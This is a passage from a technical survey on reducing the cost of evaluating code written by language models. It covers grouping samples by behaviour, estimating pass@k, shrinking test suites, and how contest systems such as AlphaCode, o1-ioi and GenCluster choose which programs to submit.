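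AE's other two rules compare edits to the same program, so they don't apply directly to samples written from scratch. Comparing compiled code can still find some of the equivalent programs that the dead-code rule would catch, because the compiler deletes useless assignments in any program.

Shared execution requires programs with a common code base, such as patches to one repository. Suppose an evaluator runs a ten-second test on 100 patches, and the test reaches the edited code after eight seconds. Running the patches separately takes 1,000 seconds. Split-stream execution runs the first eight seconds once and the remaining two 100 times, for a total of 208 seconds. As with f1x, a test that never reaches any edited code needs only one run for all 100 patches. In a large repository, most tests may never reach edited code, and an evaluator can avoid repeating them without any forking by recording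 which lines each test executes.

Xiao and colleagues have come closest to showing that this works for patches from a model. While one patch runs, their Java tool, ExpressAPR, records the effects of the others in a tree of the states they lead to, without forking. Each later run follows a branch that no earlier run has explored. ExpressAPR therefore needs one run per class of equivalent patches, as f1x does, but it can handle almost any change to a statement.

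Across patches from four repair tools, ExpressAPR was 137 times as fast as compiling and testing each patch separately, on bugs that the tools could fix. Grouping accounts for only part of this speed-up, because ExpressAPR also compiles all the patches together, reuses the Java virtual machine and runs the tests most likely to fail first. Grouping helped most with a tool that mainly changes true-or-false conditions. Another of the four tools, Recoder, is a neural network that writes patches. On its patches for small student programs, ExpressAPR was 41.5 times as fast overall.

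ExpressAPR handled over 97% of the patches and gave the wrong verdict on at most 0.035%, because some tests behaved inconsistently. It would work less well on patches from today's coding agents, which may add functions, change class definitions and edit several files. It handles only patches that change statements and tests all others in the ordinary way.

No system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to use AE's dataflow rules, compiled-code comparison or shared execution on patches from a language model. What recent systems do use is mostly simpler:

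- PatchFusion, the tool in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026), merges patches only if their text is exactly the same. It keeps count of the copies, because a fix that recurs is useful evidence when it assembles a final patch.
- *Trae Agent* (2025) removes duplicates and patches that break existing tests before it chooses among the rest.
- *InfCode-C++* (2025) discards changes to comments and formatting, along with patches that differ only in syntax, before it runs any tests. This is the nearest to AE in purpose.
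- *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark with 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, removes duplicates and near-duplicates after testing the patches. This keeps the collection varied but saves no test runs.

Removing near-duplicates is reasonable when the only goal is a varied benchmark, but it is an unsound way to skip tests because programs with nearly identical text can behave differently. For example, `i > 0` and `i >= 0` differ by one character but give different results when `i` is 0.

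A language model can also read two patches and predict whether they will get the same test results. *Agentic Code Reasoning* gives an example from the web framework Django, in which two patches are meant to print the last two digits of a year, one with `format` and the other with the `%` operator. They look equivalent, but in that file `format` refers to one of Django's own functions, which expects a date, so the first patch crashes. The model missed the crash when it simply gave an answer, but found it when the prompt required it to trace what each test would execute.

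With that stricter prompt, Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, correctly judged 93% of 200 randomly chosen patches against a reference solution. Text similarity with the best possible cut-off reached 73%. On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, the model was right about 89% of the time, but it called about one in six of the pairs with different results equivalent. It also took an average of 28 steps per pair, so for a fast test suite, running both patches may well take less compute than asking the model.

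## Two hundred samples from a code model: what grouping saves

Grouping 200 samples by their output on a test can't save any runs of that test, because all 200 have already run on it. To save runs, the evaluator has to find the groups some other way. Comparing parsed or compiled code needs no runs, and patches to the same codebase can share a run. Both methods can be exact.

Otherwise the evaluator has to guess, for example by running a few quick tests on every sample and assuming that samples with the same outputs will also match on the slow tests.

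Using a language model to group samples is a guess too. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted samples into classes without running them. In more than 93% of the classes with several members, all members gave the same results when executed. In the other classes, fewer than 7%, one member's result would be wrong for at least one other member.

### One task, from 10,000 runs to 900

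The figures in this example are illustrative. An evaluator draws 200 samples for a task with 50 tests, so running every sample on every test takes 10,000 runs. The task is to find a shortest route on a map. Any shortest route counts as correct, so two correct programs may give different outputs.

Parsing the samples and renaming their variables consistently shows that 80 of them are duplicates. The other 120 programs need 6,000 runs.

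The evaluator can also stop testing a program at its first failure. Suppose half of the 120 programs fail, on average at the third test. The failing programs then take 180 runs and the passing ones 3,000, or 3,180 in total. The verdicts are still exact, but the evaluator no longer has complete verdict vectors, so it can't distinguish a program that fails one test from one that fails forty.

Guessing that programs with the same outputs on a few tests will also agree on the rest reduces the number of runs further. Running ten quick tests on all 120 programs takes 1,200 runs and sorts the programs into 15 classes by output. Running the other 40 tests on one program from each class takes another 600 runs, for a total of 1,800.

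Grouping works even better when combined with stopping early. If every bad program fails one of the ten quick tests, the bad programs still take 180 runs in total. The 60 good programs take 600 runs on the quick tests and fall into three classes, whose representatives take another 120 runs.

| Method | Runs | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sample on every test | 10,000 | yes |
| Remove duplicates | 6,000 | yes |
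| Remove duplicates, stop at the first failure | 3,180 | yes |
| Remove duplicates, run ten cheap tests, then test representatives | 1,800 | no |
| The same, but stop at the first failure | 900 | no |

The drop from 3,180 test runs to 900 comes from assuming that 57 programs would pass 40 tests they never ran. Programs that find the same routes on ten small maps may well differ on a map with a million junctions, where one runs out of memory. Evaluators would also most like to skip this kind of test, because it is slow. If each small-map test takes a tenth of a second and each of the other 40 takes ten seconds, the exact method takes 6.7 hours and guessing takes 21 minutes.

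Many benchmark tasks accept only one output per test. Programs that pass all ten quick tests therefore give the same ten outputs, so all 60 good programs fall into one class, and the result for one representative is applied to all of them. This amounts to dropping 40 tests and spot-checking one program. To tell the programs apart, the evaluator would have to add quick inputs likely to expose differences, such as empty maps or maps with unreachable places.

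### When grouping pays for itself

Grouping has a cost of its own, such as the time to compile every program or to run those additional inputs. Let g be this extra cost per program, N the number of programs, A the cost of testing all of them individually, and R the cost of testing only the representatives. Grouping pays if

> N × g < A − R

If testing costs the same amount c for every program and there are K classes, this becomes

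> g / c < 1 − K / N

With 120 programs in 15 classes, the right-hand side is 0.875. Grouping may therefore use up to 87.5% of the runs in a full test of each program, or almost 44 out of 50.

Stopping at the first failure reduces this margin, because individual testing then needs fewer runs. A becomes 3,180 runs. R is 186, since three representatives pass all 50 tests and the other twelve fail at the third test on average. That leaves about 25 runs per program for grouping. If testing would stop at the first failure anyway, an evaluator who compares grouping with running every test on every program will overestimate what grouping saves.

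### Classes have to keep their size

Grouping must not change the score. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k from n samples, of which c pass every test, as

> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n without replacement all fail. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k looks reasonable, but its results are too low on average.

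In this formula, c is the number of passing samples, so each passing class adds its size to c. Suppose the three passing classes in the example contain 60, 20 and 10 of the original 200 samples. Then c is 90 and pass@1 is 90/200, or 0.45. Counting classes instead gives 3/15, or 0.20. For pass@5, the correct estimate is 0.95, but counting classes gives 0.74.

Removing duplicates causes the same problem if the evaluator doesn't record how many copies of each program there were. Sixty of the 120 distinct programs pass, which would put pass@1 at 0.50. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the estimator assumes that every sample is an independent draw from the model. A duplicate is a separate draw that produced the same program, so dropping it hides how often the model writes that program.

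Weighting by size also means one wrong verdict can change the estimate a lot. Suppose six samples in the class of 60 would fail one of the expensive tests. The true pass@1 is then 84/200, or 0.42. The estimate is 0.45 if the representative is one of the 54 good samples, but only 0.15 if it is one of the six bad ones.

The evaluator can at least make these errors cancel out on average by choosing the representative at random from all the samples in the class, duplicates included. In the example, the estimate is then 0.45 nine times out of ten and 0.15 otherwise, which averages 0.42. The errors need not cancel if the evaluator chooses the shortest or most readable program instead. Even with random choice, they cancel only for pass@1. For larger k, the formula rises more and more slowly as c grows, so the average estimate is too low. In the example, the average estimate of pass@5 would be 0.91,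 while the true value is 0.94.

### Re-running a few programs to check the guess

To estimate how often the guess is wrong, the evaluator can pick r programs at random from those that are not representatives, run the skipped tests on them and compare the verdicts with those of their representatives. If a share ε of all the non-representatives has the wrong verdict, the chance of finding no disagreement in r checks is about (1 − ε)^r, which falls below 5% once ε exceeds roughly 3/r. So if all r verdicts agree, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/r.

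Checking the grouping by re-running skipped programs takes too many runs for a single task. In the example without early stopping, grouping saved 4,200 runs by skipping 40 tests on each of 105 programs. Re-running 30 of those programs takes 1,200 runs and only shows that the error rate is below about 10%. Lowering that bound to 3% would require re-running 100 of the 105, which uses up almost the entire saving.

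The check makes more sense across many tasks. For 100 tasks like this one, grouping saves 420,000 runs. Re-running 300 programs, three from each task, uses 12,000 of those runs. If no verdict changes, the upper bound on the overall error rate is about 1%. If two change, the bound rises to about 2.1%, and the tests that changed them are good candidates for the set used for grouping.

Even if only 1% of the verdicts on programs that are not representatives are wrong, the errors could all fall in one task. The 100 tasks contain 10,500 such programs, and 1% of them is 105, as many as one task contains. Checking three per task would reveal a task in which all these verdicts are wrong, but if only a tenth were wrong, the checks would find no errors about 73% of the time. This is acceptable for an average over the benchmark, but an evaluator who needs a reliable result for one particular task should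 run all its tests.

Re-running also can't reveal faults that the full test suite misses. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) introduces ProbeGen, which uses a language model to look for inputs on which two programs differ. On a common benchmark, it showed that about 18% of the samples that had passed all the unit tests differed from the reference solution. Such samples all pass the tests, so their verdicts would agree in the check above.

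### How alike real samples are

How much grouping can save depends on K, the number of classes, which few studies report directly. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) is the most relevant. In it, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues studied whether running two programs from language models side by side could make a system more reliable, which only works if the programs fail on different inputs. They collected 24,800 programs for each of three contest problems, using 14 models, none from the current generation, with four programming languages and up to five temperatures.

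Almeida and colleagues put programs with the same verdict vector into one class. They don't report the number of classes, but their figures show the sizes of the two simplest, one for programs that pass every test and one for programs that fail every test.

| Problem and type of model | Programs | Pass every test | Fail every test | Share in these two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, commercial | 6,800 | 5,655 | 881 | 96% |
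| 3n+1, open-weight | 18,000 | 5,848 | 6,067 | 66% |
| Factovisors, commercial | 6,800 | 4,114 | 1,418 | 81% |
| Factovisors, open-weight | 18,000 | 1,770 | 7,119 | 49% |
| Factors and Factorials, commercial | 6,800 | 523 | 2,556 | 45% |
| Factors and Factorials, open-weight | 18,000 | 682 | 15,859 | 92% |

These shares are high, but the class of programs that fail every test isn't very useful to an evaluator. It includes programs that don't compile, and its members may have nothing in common except failing. Each of them also takes at most one run if the evaluator stops at the first failure.

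Programs that pass every test need many more test runs. For 3n+1, which has 5,000 tests, the 5,655 passing programs from commercial models account for 28 million of the 34 million possible runs, and stopping early can't save any of these. As models improve and more of their programs pass, early stopping saves less, and evaluators have more to gain from grouping or from cutting tests.

(Endless loops are a special case, because they make a failing program expensive. Almeida and colleagues needed complete verdict vectors, so they couldn't stop at the first failure, but they gave up on a program after 30 timeouts in a row. At 0.2 seconds per test, a program that never finishes then takes six seconds instead of 1,000.)

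The programs outside these two classes can also be quite similar. For Factors and Factorials, 3,721 of the 6,800 programs from commercial models pass some tests and fail others. Almeida and colleagues suspect that details such as the exact output format cause these failures, in which case many of the programs probably fail in the same way. Their measure of diversity fits this explanation. It is the average failure rate of single programs divided by the average rate at which two programs fail on the same test. For this problem it is about 1.15, so when one program fails a test, a second also fails it about 87% of the time.

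Raising the temperature made little difference for that problem but a larger one for the other two. At the highest temperature, the ratio reached 3.51 for 3n+1 and 4.73 for Factovisors, so when one program failed, a second also failed only 28% and 21% of the time, respectively. The number of usable programs for Factovisors fell from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest. A temperature that gives more varied samples will therefore tend to leave less to group.

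Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, grouped programs by output signature, which is closer to what an evaluator would do. They drew 32 programs for each of 108 tasks that specify the input format but not what to compute. Samples for such tasks should vary more than those for a task with one right answer, so the results probably understate the redundancy in an ordinary benchmark.

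Shypula and colleagues found that models trained on preferences between outputs produced more duplicates among their valid programs (those that ran without errors) than models trained only on example answers. They also found that, for a given model, the share of distinct programs fell as the number of samples grew. They explain that this share must approach zero if a model can produce only a limited number of behaviours.

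Because of the same effect, grouping helps little with coding agents, for which evaluators may draw only five samples per task. In the shortest-route example, 200 samples fall into 15 classes. If the twelve failing classes are about equally large, five samples from the same model would fall into four classes on average. The evaluator could then skip one of the five programs, compared with 185 of the 200.

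Training can also change how similar the text of the samples is. In *Beyond pass@k: Redundancy-Aware RLVR for Multi-Sample Code Generation*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) drew 200 samples per problem and compared them with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and formatting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct programs made the samples more alike in 57% of 2,745 comparisons and less alike in 36%, though the average change was small. Training that rewarded the model if at least one of several samples was correct made them less alike in 67%.

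Le Bronnec and colleagues then rewarded dissimilar samples directly, which raised one model's pass@10 on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, from 88.0% to 98.5%. Samples from such a model would contain fewer textual duplicates. But grouping by output could work as well as before, because correct programs for a task with one right answer give the same outputs even when their code differs.

In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) also studied the code of correct programs. They drew 50 samples for each of 1,000 contest problems from 24 models and estimated how many different algorithms the correct ones used, on a scale whose minimum, 1, means all solutions are alike. The most varied model scored 4.84, compared with 14.27 for human solutions. Repeatedly asking a model for a solution unlike its earlier ones produced more variety, reaching 70.5% of the human score with 25 solutions each from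 the model and from humans.

The score of 4.84 suggests that correct samples from one model contain few ideas, which matters to someone who has to read them. It doesn't mean that an evaluator could test five programs in place of 50. Two programs that use the same algorithm can still differ in a bug, and Jangra and Muresan measure similarity with a neural network trained on language models' judgments.

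### Fewer tests instead of fewer programs

The other way to save runs is to shorten the test suite. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, first made HumanEval's suite much longer, because too many wrong programs passed it. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function to return the sorted common elements of two lists. The function sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. HumanEval's inputs happened not to reveal the mistake. Their tool, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1, and the measured pass@k of the 26 models fell by up to 28.9%.

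With 200 samples for each of 164 problems, the longer suite takes up to 25 million runs per model. Liu and colleagues therefore also built a short version with 16.1 tests per problem, which takes about 530,000. They first listed what the suite had to achieve:

- run every branch of the reference solution that the full suite runs
- catch every mutant of the reference solution that the full suite catches
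- catch every wrong sample from other models that the full suite catches

A greedy algorithm then repeatedly added the test that met the most remaining requirements, until every requirement was met. The short suite is 47 times smaller than the long one and almost as effective. Some evaluations still use the long suite. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which models revise their code over several rounds, uses an average of 784 tests per HumanEval problem.

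Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, calculate a limit on the number of tests that an evaluator needs. They write the results of wrong programs as a table of ones and zeros, in which 1 means that the program fails the test. Their example has four programs and four tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
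| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2. Programs that get the same results on those two tests therefore also get the same result on test 3, and a program that passes both also passes test 3. So tests 1, 2 and 4 are enough to catch all four programs and to separate all the verdict vectors. In general, the number of tests needed is at most the rank of the table, which is the number of columns left after removing those that are combinations of others. The rank was below 20 for most of the contest problems that Luo and colleagues examined, but close to 30 for some.

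Luo and colleagues also use the table to select wrong programs to judge how good a set of tests is. One test-generation method caught almost 100% of all the wrong programs, but just over 50% of the selected ones. Most wrong programs contain common, obvious errors, so a method that finds only those can score well on the full set. The most common error shouldn't dominate a measure of whether tests catch different kinds of error, whereas pass@k has to count every copy of a program because it measures how often a model succeeds.

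Filling in such a table requires running every program on every test, so the shorter suite saves work only when the evaluator uses it on new samples. For this reason, when Liu and colleagues measured how well the short suite worked on a given model, they selected its tests using samples from other models. The evaluator can select the tests once and reuse them on each new model, but must group each new set of samples separately.

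The two methods also make different errors. Dropping tests can only turn failures into passes, so any error makes the score too high. Merging programs that behave differently can make the score too high or too low, because incorrect programs pass if their representative passes and correct ones fail if it fails.

An evaluator can use both. In the shortest-route example, a suite of ten well-chosen tests takes 780 runs with early stopping. Running the other 40 tests on one representative of each of the three passing classes brings the total to 900 and may reveal failures that the ten tests missed.

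## Programming contests: choosing which samples to submit

An AI system in a programming contest can run its samples on its own machines as often as time allows, but it may submit only a few programs to the contest's judge, which is the oracle. Some systems therefore run every sample on extra inputs, put samples with the same outputs in one class, and use the classes to avoid submitting the same mistake twice.

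The practice goes back to AlphaCode, DeepMind's system from 2022, which drew up to a million samples per problem and submitted ten. AlphaCode first discarded the roughly 99% of samples that failed the example tests in the problem statement, but tens of thousands could remain. A separate model then wrote new inputs from the problem description. AlphaCode ran up to 8,192 samples on 50 of these inputs, grouped them by output signature and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, grouping raised the share of validation problems solved from 31.8% to 34.2% with a million samples per problem.

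### OpenAI's o1-ioi

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem consists of subtasks, some of which have smaller inputs or extra restrictions. A contestant may submit 50 programs per problem, and the best result on each subtask counts. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training in programming. As OpenAI explains in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the system did the following for each subtask:

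1. It drew 10,000 samples, using a problem statement that left out the other subtasks.
2. The model wrote generators (programs that produce random inputs) and validators (programs that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules). The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 inputs this way.
3. It ran the samples on these inputs and put two programs in the same class only if all 256 outputs matched.
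4. It scored each sample with a learned scoring function, and took errors on the generated inputs and failures on the public tests into account. A class's score was the average of its members' scores, minus a penalty for every sample already submitted from that class.
5. It submitted the best sample from the best class, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down, and stopped work on a subtask once it had full marks.

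(The paper gives 10,000 samples per subtask in its description of the method, but 10,000 per problem in its results.)

The penalty makes the system move on after a failure without ruling out a class for good. Suppose class A has an average score of 0.9, class B has 0.8, and the penalty is 0.15. The system submits from A first, and when that fails, A's score drops to 0.75. It then submits from B, whose score drops to 0.65 after another failure, and returns to A. Returning can make sense because programs with the same 256 outputs may still differ on the judge's tests.

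The system also reused the judge's verdicts. Once a program had solved an easy subtask, the system used its outputs as reference answers. For any harder subtask that included the easy one, it dropped all samples whose outputs differed from these answers. One successful submission could provide up to 256 reference answers. But if a problem accepted several outputs for the same input, this filter could discard correct programs.

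In the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, and submitting all 10,000 samples would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. OpenAI's procedure therefore gained 57 points over random choice, out of the 206 that submitting everything would have gained. OpenAI doesn't report how many of those 57 points came from grouping and how many from scoring. On the contest site Codeforces, rejecting samples that failed the public tests raised the system's rating from 1807 to 2092, and the rest of the procedure raised it to 2214.

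OpenAI later tried its o3 model on the same six problems without any grouping. It drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that used the most computation, which scored 395.64 points. While working on a solution, o3 often writes a second, slow but simple program and compares the outputs of the two. So some of the checking that o1-ioi did across samples now happens within a single sample. But o3 is also a stronger model, and OpenAI doesn't report how it would have scored with grouping.

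OpenAI used simple selection methods in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025) reports that another model and a basic heuristic chose the submissions at that year's IOI. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a model chose them. Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the first submission was correct on 11 of the 12 problems and the ninth was correct on the last one. Grouping could not have reduced the number of submissions on those 11 problems.

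### GenCluster

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) adapts OpenAI's procedure for models that anyone can download. Its system, GenCluster, draws up to 5,000 samples per subtask. The model writes 100 generators and 100 validators, and GenCluster collects 100 inputs with the same 75% rule. It then groups the programs into classes by hashing their outputs, and removes any class whose programs give an empty output on at least one input, for instance because they crash.

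GenCluster ranks the remaining classes with a tournament. It represents each class by the sample with the longest reasoning and compares that sample with the representatives of ten randomly chosen other classes. In each comparison, the model reads both programs and picks the better one. GenCluster then submits programs from the classes with the most wins.

With the model gpt-oss-120b on the IOI 2025 problems, GenCluster scored 332.27 points with 50 samples per subtask and 446.75 with 5,000. The higher score would have earned a gold medal. Samadi and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing from the 5,000 samples:

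| Grouping | How the system chose | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | At random | 300.10 |
| No | Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Yes | Largest classes first | 299.87 |
| Yes | Classes whose outputs were most common | 314.22 |
| Yes | Tournament, random representatives | 406.49 |
| Yes | Tournament, representatives with the longest reasoning | 446.75 |

Grouping gains almost nothing here without a good way to rank the classes. (The next section covers whether a class's size is a sign of correctness.) Grouping does make the tournament smaller, since only one program per class has to compete. Even so, the tournament used 7.3 billion tokens, as many as generating the samples. Samadi and colleagues didn't hold a tournament among ungrouped samples, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on grouping.

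Choosing the longest reasoning, much like OpenAI's rule for o3, did worse than choosing at random, though it did help when picking a representative within a class. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an IOI entry that drew 500 samples per problem, filtered them and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. The best rule may depend on the model. GenCluster's results with 5,000 samples come from a single pool, so small differences in the table mean little.

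Samadi and colleagues found that using more inputs made classes purer, with less mixing of good and bad programs, but also smaller and more numerous, so using more isn't always better. The best sample was in one of the 50 top-ranked classes for 35 of the 39 subtasks. However, 50 submissions for each of six problems average fewer than eight per subtask, so a good class can rank fairly high and still have no sample submitted.

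### Where the inputs come from

Both systems need valid inputs for a problem they haven't solved. An invalid input can split a class of correct programs because the problem statement doesn't specify how to handle it, so one program might crash while another returns 0. With GenCluster, such an input could remove a class of correct programs if they all crash on it.

The 75% vote protects against a bug in a few validators, but not against a misunderstanding that most of them share. In *AutoCode* (2025), a model instead writes ten valid inputs and 30 that break a rule only slightly, and the system keeps whichever of three validators classifies the most inputs correctly. This tests the validators on difficult cases, but the model that labels those cases could make the same mistake as the validators.

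An evaluator who already has some tests can check validators against inputs known to be valid, as in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025). The method produced 289 validators, 280 in the first round. But checking against valid inputs can only catch validators that are too strict, and one that accepts everything would pass. The paper therefore also checks whether 95% of known correct solutions agree on each generated input.

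Valid inputs can still be too easy to expose differences between programs. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, separate this problem from two others: the model may not have written a correct program, or the selection rule may pick the wrong one. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks, the main obstacle was that tests written by the model failed to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. A better ranking rule that relies on the same test results can't fix that.

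Even with good inputs, grouping programs by exact output can put correct programs in different groups when a problem allows several correct outputs for the same input, as about a quarter of AlphaCode's validation problems did.

### GenCorrect: ten programs that look different

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) presents GenCorrect, which selects dissimilar programs instead of using GenCluster's exact classes. GenCorrect runs for up to five rounds. In each round, it draws 200 samples per problem and submits ten, then shows the model the scores and some of the submitted programs before the next round.

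To choose the ten, GenCorrect first picks the program that looks most complete, judging by features such as whether it compiles and has a main function. It then repeatedly adds the program least like those already picked:

> next pick = the program whose highest similarity to any earlier pick is lowest

After ten picks, it assigns each remaining program to the most similar pick, then submits the most complete-looking program from each of the ten groups.

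GenCorrect measures similarity by comparing short sequences of tokens in the code, so it only has to compile the samples, not run them. But it can submit two programs that look different and contain the same mistake. It can also group a correct program with a nearly identical wrong one and submit only the wrong one.

On IOI 2025, the larger of two models scored 343.9 points with its ten submissions in the first round, while submitting all 200 samples would have scored about 505. After five rounds, it reached 502.0, so with feedback, 50 submissions scored about as much as 200 would have without it, although this took 1,000 samples per problem. GenCluster used up to 195,000 samples for the 39 subtasks, compared with 6,000 for GenCorrect's six problems. Ficek and colleagues don't compare their choice of ten with a random one, so most of the gain could come from the feedback. *Nemotron-Cascade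 2* (2026) reports a gold-medal score of 439.28 on the same problems with a similar feedback loop and 40 samples per round.

Ficek and colleagues went back to running programs for the last round of their live attempt at IOI 2026. They drew 1,000 samples per problem, ran them on 100 generated inputs and ranked the samples with a scoring script that the model wrote. The system scored 535.4 points, more than the best human contestant's 498.27. In five later attempts, the ordinary version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score is within that range, so it isn't clear that the extra runs helped.

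### DiffCodeGen: grouping by distance

DiffCodeGen can submit only one program. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, designed it for a user who wants a single answer and has no tests. It draws 18 samples, picks one at random and runs a fuzzer on it for a minute. A fuzzer keeps changing inputs and saves those that make the program execute new parts of its code. DiffCodeGen then runs all 18 samples on the saved inputs and calculates a distance between every two programs:

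> d(p, q) = the share of inputs on which p and q give different results

DiffCodeGen compares two programs only on inputs for which both have a valid result. It starts with every program in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between them until two remain. It then returns the medoid of the larger group, which is the program with the smallest total distance to the others in that group.

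Fuzzing finds inputs that random generation might miss, but only for the program it runs on. If a different sample handles numbers above a million separately, nothing steers the fuzzer toward them.

On 511 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the small model GPT-4.1-nano solved 47.4% with a single sample and 54.4% with DiffCodeGen. Most of this gain came without grouping, since returning the medoid of all 18 samples solved 53.4%. Splitting the samples into two groups added one percentage point, or about five problems, while three, four or five groups gave between 53.0% and 53.6%. He and colleagues don't report a version with exact classes.

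### Exact equality or distance

A small example shows the advantages and drawbacks of using a distance. Suppose the evaluator runs three programs, P, Q and R, on 100 inputs, four of which are invalid. P and Q are correct but react differently to the invalid inputs. R gives the same outputs as P except on one valid input, where R is wrong.

| Pair | Inputs with different outputs | Distance | Same exact class? |
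|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q (both correct) | 4 | 0.04 | no |
| P and R (R is wrong) | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Q and R (R is wrong) | 5 | 0.05 | no |

Exact equality separates the two correct programs, P and Q, because they differ on four inputs that shouldn't count. A distance can keep them together, and it also tolerates an occasional timeout or a rare formatting difference. But R is closer to P than Q is, so any cut-off that groups P with Q also groups P with R. The judge would give R no points for that subtask if the tests included a case like the one R gets wrong.

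Splitting a class of correct programs does little harm if the system still submits one of them, but splitting a class of wrong programs wastes submissions on the same mistake. Merging correct and wrong programs is the worst error, because if a wrong program is submitted to represent the class and fails, the system can give up on the rest of the class, including the correct programs. This is another reason for o1-ioi to penalise a class after a failure instead of discarding it.

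Distances also take more work to compute. Eighteen samples form 153 pairs, but 10,000 form about 50 million, and each pair has up to 256 outputs to compare. A system can avoid most of this work by first using hashes to group samples with identical outputs, then measuring distances only between the groups.

A distance between programs is useful for choosing varied ones to submit, but not for giving one program's verdict to another. An evaluator has no evidence that two programs' verdicts differ if the programs match on every input, but a difference on 1% of the inputs is enough to show cases where one could be right and the other wrong.

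### Paying in runs for fewer verdicts

With 10,000 samples and 256 inputs, o1-ioi's grouping takes 2.56 million runs per subtask. At a tenth of a second each, they would take about 71 hours on one processor core, or just over four minutes on 1,000 cores. GenCluster's grouping takes 500,000 runs per subtask, or 19.5 million for all 39 subtasks. Grouping would not be worthwhile if the judge accepted unlimited submissions without penalty.

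Grouping samples by behaviour can also help an evaluator whose oracle is slow, limited or expensive. Suppose the samples are programs that control a machine, and the oracle is a test rig that needs ten minutes per program. Judging 200 samples on the rig takes about 33 hours. Running them all on 50 inputs in a simulator, at a tenth of a second per run, takes about 17 minutes. If the samples fall into 15 classes, judging one from each class takes another two and a half hours.

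The break-even condition from the previous section applies here too. With m inputs, a cost of r per run and a cost of q per verdict, grouping N samples into K classes pays if

> m × r / q < 1 − K / N

In the example, the left-hand side is five seconds divided by ten minutes, or 0.008, and the right-hand side is 0.925. If the oracle only compares outputs with stored answers on the same 50 inputs, the left-hand side is about 1, and grouping can't save time.

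Evaluators shouldn't copy the contest systems' ranking, which is meant to find one working program. They usually want to know how often the model writes one, and judging only the most promising classes would overstate that rate. If there are 60 classes and the budget allows 30 verdicts, the evaluator can pick 30 samples at random and use the oracle once for each class among them. The share of the 30 samples that pass is then an unbiased estimate of pass@1, as long as no class mixes passing and failing programs. Several of the samples will probably share a class, which leaves some verdicts for checking whether classes are mixed.

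Feeding the judge's verdicts back to the model, as GenCorrect does, makes later samples depend on earlier ones, so the pass@k formula no longer applies. The evaluator instead measures the model's performance with the help of 50 verdicts.

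## Judging samples without reference answers

Unlike contest problems, most new programming tasks have no known correct outputs, but an evaluator can still run many samples on the same inputs and check whether their outputs agree. Functional clustering uses wide agreement as a sign that a program is right, while a measure called incoherence uses disagreement as proof that some program is wrong. Both methods avoid the need for reference answers but require more samples and more runs.

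### Answering only when enough samples agree

Ravuri and Amarasinghe designed functional clustering for users who would rather get no program than a wrong one. It has four steps:

1. A model writes n programs for the task.
2. A model writes m test inputs, but not the outputs that should go with them.
3. Every program runs on every input, and programs with the same output signature form a class.
4. If the largest class contains at least a share τ of the programs, the user gets any program from it. Otherwise the user gets no answer.

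Correct programs can take many forms, but they all give the same outputs and so end up in one class. Mistakes are more varied and should scatter over many small classes. Counting by behaviour also measures a model's confidence more fairly than the probability of a particular text does. If a model writes two equivalent programs with probability 0.3 each, their class has a probability of 0.6.

With only n samples, the observed share of a class may differ from its true share C. Ravuri and Amarasinghe limit the chance that a class with C below τ reaches the threshold by luck:

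> P(observed share ≥ τ) ≤ exp(−n × D)
>
> D = τ ln(τ / C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ) / (1 − C))

With 100 samples, a threshold of 0.57 and a true share of 0.37, D is about 0.082 and the limit is below 0.03%. But the limit concerns only the size of the class. If a model makes the same mistake in 60% of its programs, the class containing that mistake reaches the threshold about three times in four, and drawing more samples makes this more likely.

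### How many inputs it takes to separate two programs

If a difference affects a share δ of inputs, each random input misses it with probability 1 − δ, so m random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − δ)^m, as in the sorting example at the beginning.

| Share of inputs affected (δ) | Missed by 100 inputs | Missed by 300 inputs | Missed by 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
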